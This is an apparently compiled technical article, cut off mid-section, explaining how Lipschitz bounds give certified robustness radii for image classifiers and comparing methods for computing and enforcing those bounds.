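# Neural Networks with Provably Small Lipschitz Constants as a Route to Certified Robustness

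## How a small Lipschitz constant guarantees a prediction

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that aims to prove that a classifier's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. One family of proofs uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a neural network cannot stretch distances by more than a known factor, a small change in its input can change its output by only a limited amount. A single run of the network therefore gives both a prediction and a radius within which no change to the input can alter that prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, reduces the practical problem to building networks with a known constant and training them to separate the classes widely.

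Researchers want proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost invisibly to make a classifier get them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such inputs for every network they studied. One of their networks classified 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the digits correctly classified. Random testing therefore reveals little about the worst case. Testing with deliberate attacks is better, but when one attack fails, a cleverer one might still succeed. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that other researchers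 broke many of the defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 soon after the acceptances were announced.

### Scores, distances and the constant

A classifier with ten classes computes ten numbers, called scores or logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's.

An image is a list of numbers, and a perturbation is the list of changes to them. A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the max norm is the largest absolute change, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing one pixel value by 0.3 has the same Euclidean norm, 0.3, as changing a hundred pixel values by 0.03 each. But the second perturbation is ten times smaller in the max norm and ten times larger in the 1-norm.

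The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a smooth function with a single output, L equals the greatest length of its gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review. The constant over all inputs is the global constant; the local constant takes in only the pairs within a small region around one input. In practice people seldom know either exactly and work with a Lipschitz bound, a number that they have proven to be at least as large as the constant. A bound that is too high does no harm to the validity of what follows, but it makes the result weaker. A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose construction keeps the constant from exceeding 1.

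### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose a network predicts class A for some input, with a margin m over the runner-up, and L is a Lipschitz bound for its whole list of scores in Euclidean distance. A perturbation of Euclidean length e lowers the score of A by some amount u and raises the score of a rival class B by some amount v. Since B started at least m behind, the prediction can switch to B only if u + v reaches m.

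The Lipschitz bound limits u and v jointly. Both are entries in the list of score changes, and that list has length at most L · e, so √(u² + v²) ≤ L · e. The sum u + v can be larger than this, but not by much. The identity (u + v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u − v)² shows that, for a given √(u² + v²), the sum is greatest when u and v are equal, and that it never exceeds √2 · √(u² + v²). Hence

u + v ≤ √2 · L · e.

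As long as √2 · L · e stays below m, no rival can catch up. The certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change, is therefore

r = m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the formula in essentially this way. A perturbation of length exactly r could produce a tie, so it is safer to apply the guarantee only to perturbations shorter than r. The argument does not depend on the cause of the perturbation. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that this type of guarantee holds equally for any method of attack, for noise and for a failing sensor.

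If a network with L = 1 gives an image the scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.40 and the certified radius is 0.40/√2, or about 0.283. Researchers often write radii as fractions of 255, because image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this radius is about 72/255. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie is for "cat" to fall by 0.20 and "dog" to rise by 0.20. That moves the scores a distance of √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.283, and because L = 1, the input must move at least as far.

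### Other norms, and constants for single classes

In other norms only the factor √2 changes, provided that the inputs and the scores are measured in the same norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the radius for the general p-norm as (2^(1/p)/2) · m/L. That is m/L for the 1-norm, 0.707 · m/L for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and m/(2L) for the max norm. The factor is smallest for the max norm because the favourite's score can fall by the full L · e while the rival's rises by the same amount, whereas under the 1-norm the two changes can total at most L · e. L also differs between norms, so the larger factor for the 1-norm does not by itself imply a better guarantee.

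The certified radius also depends on what L bounds. Some designs bound each score separately, so that no single score changes by more than L times the Euclidean distance, but the list of scores as a whole may. The predicted class's score can then fall by the full L times the distance while a rival's rises by the same amount, so the radius is m/(2L) even in Euclidean distance. For the cat image, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.283. If the scores have different constants, the margin over each rival is divided by the sum of that rival's constant and the predicted class's constant, and the certified radius is the smallest result over all rivals.

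Adding the two constants is pessimistic because it assumes that a single perturbation lowers the top score and raises the rival's score, each at its maximum rate. If two scores rise at the same rate with the brightness of the image, their separate constants add up to twice that rate, even though brightness never changes the gap between them. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore bound the difference of the two scores directly, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) includes a variant of its method with such a constant for each pair of classes. If K is the constant of the difference, the radius is the minimum, over all rivals, of the gap in scores divided by K. The runner-up does not always give this minimum. If "dog" trails by 0.40 with K = 0.8 and "truck" trails by 0.50 with K = 1.4, their radii are 0.50 and 0.357, so the certified radius is 0.357.

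Tsuzuku and colleagues bound these pairwise constants with little computation. When the last layer is a matrix with one row of weights per class, K is at most the Lipschitz bound of everything before that layer times the Euclidean distance between the two classes' rows. For perpendicular rows of length 1, that distance is √2, which gives the earlier formula. Rows of the same length that point in more similar directions are closer together, so the certified radius is larger.

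Local Lipschitz constants can increase the certified radius further. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp changes. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, a constant proven for a ball of radius R around the input cannot certify a radius larger than R.

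### Why a margin proves nothing on its own

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so rescaling the scores changes the margin but not the radius. If we divide all the network's scores by 10, "cat" still wins on the cat image, now with 0.07 against 0.03. The margin drops to 0.04 and the Lipschitz constant to 0.1, so the radius is 0.04/(1.414 × 0.1), again 0.283. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions, accuracy and robustness to attack.

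Scaling the scores does change the stated confidence. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, a margin of 0.40 corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Multiplying the scores by 25 raises that to 99.995% without changing the decision. Practitioners use this method, called temperature scaling, to make probabilities match observed frequencies, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that it leaves accuracy unchanged. *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature and the Lipschitz constant as interchangeable scaling factors on the scores. High confidence is therefore not evidence of robustness. The certificate has to use the Lipschitz constant of the scaled scores. If the scores are multiplied by 10 but L stays at 1 in the formula, the program will report a false radius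 of 2.83.

A large margin with an unknown L therefore proves nothing. Nearly every ordinary network has a finite constant, but computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and bounds that are quick to compute can be too high to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the constants of the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 790,000. With that as L, even a margin of 20 certifies a radius of only 0.00002, roughly 0.002 percent of the distance from black to white in a single pixel value. They stress that although small bounds rule out adversarial examples, large bounds do not establish that any exist.

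### Stating a requirement

A requirement for certified robustness has to specify a norm, a radius and the scale of the inputs. The choice of norm matters more than low-dimensional intuition suggests. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) compares a Euclidean ball with a max-norm ball of equal volume in that many dimensions and bounds their overlap at about 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ of that volume, so a guarantee for one ball covers almost none of the other.

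A Euclidean guarantee can be converted into a max-norm guarantee, but the radius shrinks considerably. If no input value changes by more than t, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most t times the square root of the number of values. For CIFAR-10, that square root is about 55.4, so the radius of 72/255 from the example covers max-norm perturbations only up to 1.3/255. Covering 8/255, a common max-norm setting for attacks on CIFAR-10, would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

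Errors of scale are easier to miss. Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, distances grow by a factor of 4, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz on the normalised values is only 4-Lipschitz on the pixels. Its radius of 0.283 shrinks to 0.071 in the original pixel units, which an attacker works in. A complete requirement might therefore specify Euclidean distance, pixel values from 0 to 1 before any normalisation, and a radius of 36/255 for a stated share of a named test set.

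The usual radius for CIFAR images is 36/255. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) chose it to give a Euclidean ball of roughly the same volume as a max-norm ball of radius 2/255, using the conversion factor √(d/π), where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. Using all 3,072 colour values would give about 62.5/255. The radius is still suitable for comparing networks with one another, but the claimed equivalence to 2/255 does not hold for colour images.

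*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results at a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. This radius is about seven times 36/255, but an ImageNet image at the customary resolution has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image. An attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can therefore change each value by about 0.65/255 in either case, which is less than one step of the stored scale. If the attacker changes values by exactly one step, the radius allows changes to 1,296 CIFAR values or 65,025 ImageNet values, about 43% of the image in both cases. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation on a single value can change it by 36 steps on CIFAR and by all 255 steps, from black to white, on ImageNet.

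These perturbations are small. The adversarial images that Szegedy and colleagues made for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065 per value, or about 1.7/255, so a certificate at radius 1.0 would not have ruled out a typical one. Tests with attacks also tend to use larger radii. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), for example, attacks CIFAR-10 classifiers at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, three and a half times 36/255. A table that lists certified results at 36/255 beside attack results at 0.5 will mislead readers, because the two measure different things.

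The distance between images of different classes limits the certified radius one can sensibly require. If two such images lie a distance D apart and both are classified correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports a minimum distance of at least 3.24 between digits in MNIST and uses a radius of 1.58, close to half that distance.

### Stable, correct, robust and certified

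A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies a lorry as a ship may receive a large certified radius for that prediction. Certified accuracy at a given radius is therefore the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius at least that large. Both conditions are needed because a constant classifier that labels every image "ship" is stable at any radius, yet is correct on only one image in ten when ten classes are equally common. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

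Brau and colleagues emphasise that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may resist every perturbation up to some size even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. Adversarial training, which feeds attacked images back into the training data, aims at robustness without providing such a proof. A classifier can also be certifiable without being robust. Hein and Andriushchenko show that, for a linear classifier, their formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

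For most networks, the certified radius underestimates the true distance to the boundary. Exceptions include what Brau and colleagues call signed distance classifiers, two-class networks whose score equals that distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much different sources contribute to the underestimate. In an ordinary small network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median size of a successful attack was 0.97. The calculated bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local estimate and the attack. After training for wide margins relative to L, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius was 1.02. All these factors are estimates, because the searches for the steepest gradients and the smallest attacks may have missed steeper gradients or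 smaller attacks. Still, the looseness of the calculated bound was by far the largest source of the original shortfall, and it is the part a designer can reduce.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. At the same norm and radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the empirical one, which can be far apart. For a margin-trained network on photographs of house numbers, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test images. Under an attack with perturbations of size 0.5, seventeen times larger, the network still classified 55% correctly. We can't tell from these results whether the network really was that stable or the attack, which ran for 100 steps without random restarts, was too weak. A complete verifier, which either proves stability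 or returns a counterexample, could in principle settle the question, but its running time grows prohibitively with the size of the network. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, can certify large networks, but it needs many runs per prediction and its certificates have a small chance of error. Once someone has proven the Lipschitz bound, a certificate based on it needs only one run and involves no randomness.

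### Origins of the idea

Brau and colleagues trace the study of these attacks to Biggio and colleagues' work on evading support vector machines and neural networks, and to Szegedy and colleagues' independent discovery of them in deep image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training, but did not try it. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees specific to each input, but for neural networks they worked out the bound only for a single hidden layer. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues trained deeper networks while holding each layer's constant near 1 by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal. Their theory limits how much an attack can raise the average loss, the quantity that training minimises, but does not give a radius for an individual image.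 Tsuzuku and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2018. They combined a global bound with each input's margin, trained the network to enlarge the resulting radius, and applied the method to a 16-layer network, to their knowledge the largest anyone had tried to certify.

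## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a given network

The certified radius depends on the Lipschitz bound L, and methods for computing L differ in how much they overestimate the true constant and how long they take.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Each of these numbers, together with its activation, is called a neuron. The most common activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU neuron therefore has slope 1 when its number is positive (the neuron is active) and slope 0 when its number is negative, so for any fixed set of active neurons the network is linear and its gradient is easy to calculate.

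The hard part is finding which set of active neurons gives the steepest gradient. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the gradient, namely its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, so the task is to find the set whose vectors have the longest sum. With 100 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) shows that this search generalises Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's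 size.

Also, some sets of neurons can never be active together. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two neurons each contribute a slope of 1, which would add up to 2 if both were active, but no input activates both. Wang and colleagues call the maximum over all sets, achievable or not, the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is never smaller than the true constant, and most of the methods below bound it instead.

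Sampling gradients at many inputs is much easier, but the resulting estimate may be too low. That would make the certified radius too large, so sampling cannot support a certificate. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, cite evidence that CLEVER, a popular sampling method, gives inaccurate results even on some small networks. They value slow, rigorous methods mainly as a ground truth for checking fast ones.

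### The product bound

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the product bound. Biases don't affect it because they shift both inputs equally, and ReLU has a constant of 1. For an ordinary ReLU network, the product bound is therefore the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

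This bound can be wrong by any factor. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with two neurons in sequence:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Each layer has a constant of 1,000, so the product bound is one million. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, which means z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

Even without such dead neurons, the product bound is too large unless each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and leaves a second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Each coordinate grows tenfold overall, so the constant is 10, but the product bound is 100.

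Kuang and colleagues collect reports of bounds that are too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The larger figure comes from an experiment on a 100-layer network with random weights, so it is weak evidence about trained classifiers of moderate depth. The error compounds with depth, and an excess of 58% per layer grows to a factor of 10²⁰ over 100 layers. AlexNet's layer bounds multiply to about 790,000, and Virmaux and Scaman left open whether values this large are close to the true constant or far above it.

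They also proposed a refinement, SeqLip, which accounts for how well the directions of greatest stretch line up between neighbouring layers. It lowered the product bound by up to a factor of 8. Luo and colleagues explain that the improvement would approach a factor of π for each pair of neighbouring wide layers if these directions were random and independent, but training makes them dependent. SeqLip also requires solving a hard maximisation problem. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out that the greedy algorithm used for this may return a value below the true constant, and so fail to give an upper bound.

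### Computing the spectral norm of a layer

The product bound is only as reliable as the spectral norms that go into it. Exact algorithms take a time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width, so most programs use power iteration. It starts with a random vector u of length 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the current estimate of the spectral norm. Rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new u.

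Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The method needs only matrix-vector products. For a convolutional layer, which applies a small filter at every position of an image, these can be computed without writing out the layer's huge matrix. Luo and colleagues add that the estimate is differentiable, so training can use it to reduce the norm.

But the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because the spectral norm is the greatest length that W can give to any unit vector, and v is just one such vector. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close, because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of their ratio. Take the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, whose spectral norm is 1, and start from the direction (1, 1). One round gives about 0.995, and ten rounds give only 0.996. If 20 layers each have spectral norm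 1 and the same one-round error, the program computes a product of about 0.906 instead of 1 and overstates every certified radius by about 10%.

A common stopping rule, which ends the computation when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 between rounds, would stop it after the second round. The estimate rises by only 0.0001 in that round, although it is still 0.005 too low. After 100 rounds it reaches 0.9998.

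Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. The algorithm sets G₀ = W and repeatedly computes

Gₖ₊₁ = Gₖᵀ Gₖ.

Every step squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. Taking the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm of Gₖ undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W at every step. If W has r non-zero singular values, the bound exceeds the spectral norm by at most a factor of r raised to the power 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. With r = 1,000 and ten steps, the excess is at most 0.34%.

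For the matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, the bound starts at the Frobenius norm, 1.407, and falls to 1.0066 after five steps and 1.00001 after eight. Stopping early makes the certified radii smaller than necessary, but they remain valid. Each step multiplies whole matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector, and the program has to rescale Gₖ along the way to keep the numbers within range. One reasonable option is to use power iteration during training and Gram iteration for the final certificate. Rounding errors can still invalidate a mathematically correct bound, a problem that belongs with the checking of certifiers.

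### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues improve on the product bound by using a property of activations that it does not use. When the input to a ReLU neuron rises, its output rises by at most the same amount and never falls. The product bound uses only the limit on the size of the change, so it also allows for an output that falls as fast as the input rises.

The function f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) shows what this is worth. Its two weight matrices have spectral norms √13 and √2, so its product bound is 5.10. Suppose x rises by 1, and let a and b be the resulting increases in the outputs of the two neurons. Then a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, so neither a(3 − a) nor b(2 − b) can be negative. Adding positive multiples of them to the squared change in f cannot make it smaller:

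(a − b)² ≤ (a − b)² + 2a(3 − a) + 3b(2 − b) = 9 − (a + b − 3)² − b² ≤ 9.

So f changes by at most 3, and the same argument scales to steps of any size. The hard part is finding multipliers, here 2 and 3, that leave a constant minus some squares. For a whole network, this search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Standard software can find the global optimum of such programs.

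Fazlyab and colleagues call the method LipSDP. One version, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier per neuron. Another, LipSDP-Layer, has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which has multipliers for pairs of neurons, as the most accurate version. Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and colleagues later showed that LipSDP-Network can fail to give an upper bound, which makes it unsuitable for certificates.

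The valid versions still overestimate the constant because they allow every combination of slopes and ignore the biases. The true constant of f is 1, since f(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. LipSDP's bound cannot go below 3 because it allows the first neuron to be on while the second is off, which never happens. For the pair of neurons with weights 1000 and −1000, its bound cannot go below one million. In another of Kuang and colleagues' constructions, 100 neurons have alternating signs. If all their biases are equal, they cancel exactly and the constant is 0. With different biases, the same weights give a constant of 50, so a method that ignores biases must give a bound of at least 50 in both cases.

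On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP's bounds almost matched the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. That norm is the constant the network would have if every neuron were always on. LipSDP's bound can never fall below it, but the true constant of a ReLU network can. For example, the norm for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is 2, while the true constant is 1. The experiments therefore show that LipSDP came close to the smallest bound it could give, but the true constants may have been lower. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer and one output, where the LipSDP-Neuron bound is at most √(π/2) times the formal constant, or about 25% above it.

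The main drawback is running time. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and over 12 minutes with 3,000. That is about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons, not far from the cubic growth that *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) gives for a semidefinite step of the same kind. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes by splitting it into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

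Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, avoid the single large matrix by working through the network one layer at a time. Their algorithm carries forward a matrix M that defines a weighted distance between the outputs of a layer. It starts from M₀ = I, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the layer's weight matrix and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers, one per neuron. As long as every Mᵢ is positive definite, no hidden layer can increase the weighted distance, so the distance at the last hidden layer is at most the Euclidean distance between the original inputs. The bound on the whole network is then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, with W the output layer's matrix and M the last of the sequence.

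Splitting the problem this way is exact, but choosing the multipliers in order can loosen the bound, because the algorithm picks each Λᵢ to suit the next layer's weights without regard to the layers after that. Each choice requires only a small semidefinite program. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same multiplier for all the neurons in a layer and computes it with a direct formula. For f, ECLipsE gives a bound of 3, the same as LipSDP, and ECLipsE-Fast gives 3.67. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms ran up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods on deep networks, with bounds that were very close or better. Passing M from layer to layer is essential for getting such tight bounds. Abdeen and colleagues show that if one assumes only that each activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and solves every layer separately, the optimum for each layer is its squared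 spectral norm, which gives the product bound again.

### Rescaling neurons

Some of the improvement doesn't require semidefinite programming. Because ReLU(αx) = α ReLU(x) for any positive α, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged, though it changes the product bound. In the earlier example, the first layer multiplies the two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the second layer multiplies them by 1 and 10. Rescaling the two neurons makes all four factors equal to √10, which reduces the product bound from 100 to 10, the true constant. Bad scaling can also make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

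Kuang and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. They used a standard optimiser to search for the scaling that gives the lowest product bound.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time (min:s) | Certified radii relative to the product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – | 1.00 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 0:31 | 1.22 |
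| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4:46 | 1.50 |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. According to the paper, the gap between the two nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. Two of the paper's four authors also created ECLipsE, so they had little reason to play down its advantage. However, the comparison covers one small network, and the constants apply to normalised images rather than to the original pixel values. On this network the plain product bound was at most 50% above ECLipsE's, far below the factors of 100 or more reported elsewhere.

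### Local bounds

All the bounds so far are global. A local bound can be lower because many neurons cannot switch on or off within a small ball around one image. Luo and colleagues describe a local method called Fast-Lip. It starts with the range of each input value within the ball and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest input each neuron could receive. If both are positive, the neuron is always on in the ball, and if both are negative, it is always off. The other neurons are undecided. The method adds up the contributions of the neurons that are always on, then lets the undecided ones contribute whatever makes the gradient largest.

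For f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), this method gives the exact local Lipschitz constant around x = 1 with a radius of 0.5. Both neurons are always on in that region, so the slope is 3 − 2 = 1, whereas LipSDP's global bound is 3. Around x = 0.2 with the same radius, both neurons can switch on or off, and the bound is 3 again. Unlike LipSDP, the method also uses the biases, since they help determine which neurons can switch.

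Local bounds are therefore most useful for small radii. As the ball grows, the ranges widen from layer to layer and more neurons become undecided, and Kuang and colleagues note that the bounds eventually become uninformative. The certified radius also can't exceed the size of the ball, so a user may have to try several sizes for each image to find the largest radius that the local constant supports, whereas a global bound is calculated once for the whole network.

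The choice of norm also matters. LipSDP and ECLipsE bound the constant for Euclidean distance, and Wang and colleagues consider bounds converted from one norm to another too loose to be useful. Their semidefinite method works directly with the max norm. On small networks, it gave bounds 20% to 60% tighter than those from existing tools.

### Is the product bound too loose to use?

Most researchers in the field have considered the product bound loose. Kuang and colleagues list seven papers and theses from 2014 to 2024 that call it conservative, very large or loose, including a thesis by Béthune that describes such bounds as "often too high to provide meaningful certificates". The evidence for this view comes mainly from networks that were not trained to have a small product bound.

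Training can bring the bound closer to the true constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin training removed most of the looseness in their calculated bound. Kuang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a chain of square matrices whose product must be the identity, so the true constant is 1. They prove that the product bound of such a chain is lowest when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and that this minimum is exactly 1. Large networks can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so a penalty on the product bound can steer training towards weights for which the bound is tight.

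They combine such a penalty with a new activation, which replaces each number x with the pair cos x and sin x. Since sin² x + cos² x = 1, this activation preserves the length of every very small change, so no neuron can go dead. It also makes the biases in the hidden layers unnecessary, because the weights on the cosine and sine can produce any shift of the wave. During training, the penalty's weight rises when the product bound exceeds a chosen limit and falls when it is below the limit.

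Kuang and colleagues compared this network on MNIST with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL, four designs that guarantee their Lipschitz constant by construction. They measured training loss at ten limits on the constant, from 10 to 100. The new network had the lowest loss at seven of the limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest, up to 16.7. At a limit of 100, the new network's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's. An ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also beat Sandwich at the three loosest limits, but at a limit of 10 its loss was about eleven times that of CPL. This suggests that the product bound can be competitive even with a standard activation when the limit is loose, but that the new activation matters when the limit is tight.

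These differences in loss correspond to small differences in radius. A loss of ε corresponds very roughly to a margin of ln(1/ε), so at a limit of 100 the margins are about 18.6 for the new network and 17.7 for Sandwich, which would give radii of about 0.131 and 0.125. At a limit of 10, the radii would be about 0.53 for the new network and 0.57 for CPL. The product bound therefore has its clearest advantage where the radii are small, and the largest radii in the comparison come from a design built on the same slope property as LipSDP. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. The comparison uses small networks on an easy data set and does not report certified accuracy. The results refute the claim that the product bound is inherently too loose, but they do not establish that it gives better certificates than the alternatives. They also offer no help beyond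 rescaling for a network already trained without such a penalty.

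## Building layers with a known bound

A designer who builds a network from scratch can fix its Lipschitz bound before training. If no layer can stretch distances, the whole network can't either, so its product bound is 1 at any depth. But the layers must not shrink distances much. If ten layers each halve every distance, the network's true constant is about 0.001, so a certificate based on L = 1 is about a thousand times smaller than it could be. Most designs therefore aim for orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues group the designs by whether the constraint acts in the loss, in a map from parameters to weights, or in the optimiser.

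### A penalty in the loss

Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W. Brau and colleagues write it as

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal.

During training, the weights settle where the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty cancel. If a layer has a single weight w, β = 1, and the classification loss falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in w, the gradients cancel at w = 1.024. Twenty such layers have a product bound of 1.61, so a certificate computed with L = 1 would overstate every radius by 61%.

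A penalty therefore does not guarantee any bound on the constant, either during training or afterwards. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) rules out such methods for certification for this reason. This objection holds only if the designer assumes that training has reached its target. The designer can still compute a rigorous bound from the finished weights and use it as L. LiResNet, a family of residual networks that is still a common baseline, takes a similar approach. According to Hu and colleagues, it estimates the constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product in the loss.

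The penalty is closely related to an exact method. With β and the step size both set to 1/2, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W by

W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

The Björck–Bowie iteration, which dates from 1971, finds the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step changes every singular value σ to (3σ − σ³)/2, so 0.8 rises to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. Small values take longer, and 0.1 needs eight steps to reach 0.998. If the singular values start between 0 and 2, none can be larger than 1 after a step. In exact arithmetic, stopping early therefore still gives a 1-Lipschitz matrix, though not quite an orthogonal one. According to the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024), 3 steps are often enough during training, and programs use more for inference, for example 15. Parseval networks lack this guarantee because they mix the steps with gradient steps on the classification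 loss.

### A map from free parameters to admissible weights

Most designs train an unrestricted matrix θ and multiply the layer's inputs by W = Φ(θ), where Φ returns only matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1. Gradients pass through Φ, so ordinary optimisers work unchanged. The bound holds at every training step and afterwards, provided the program computes Φ accurately.

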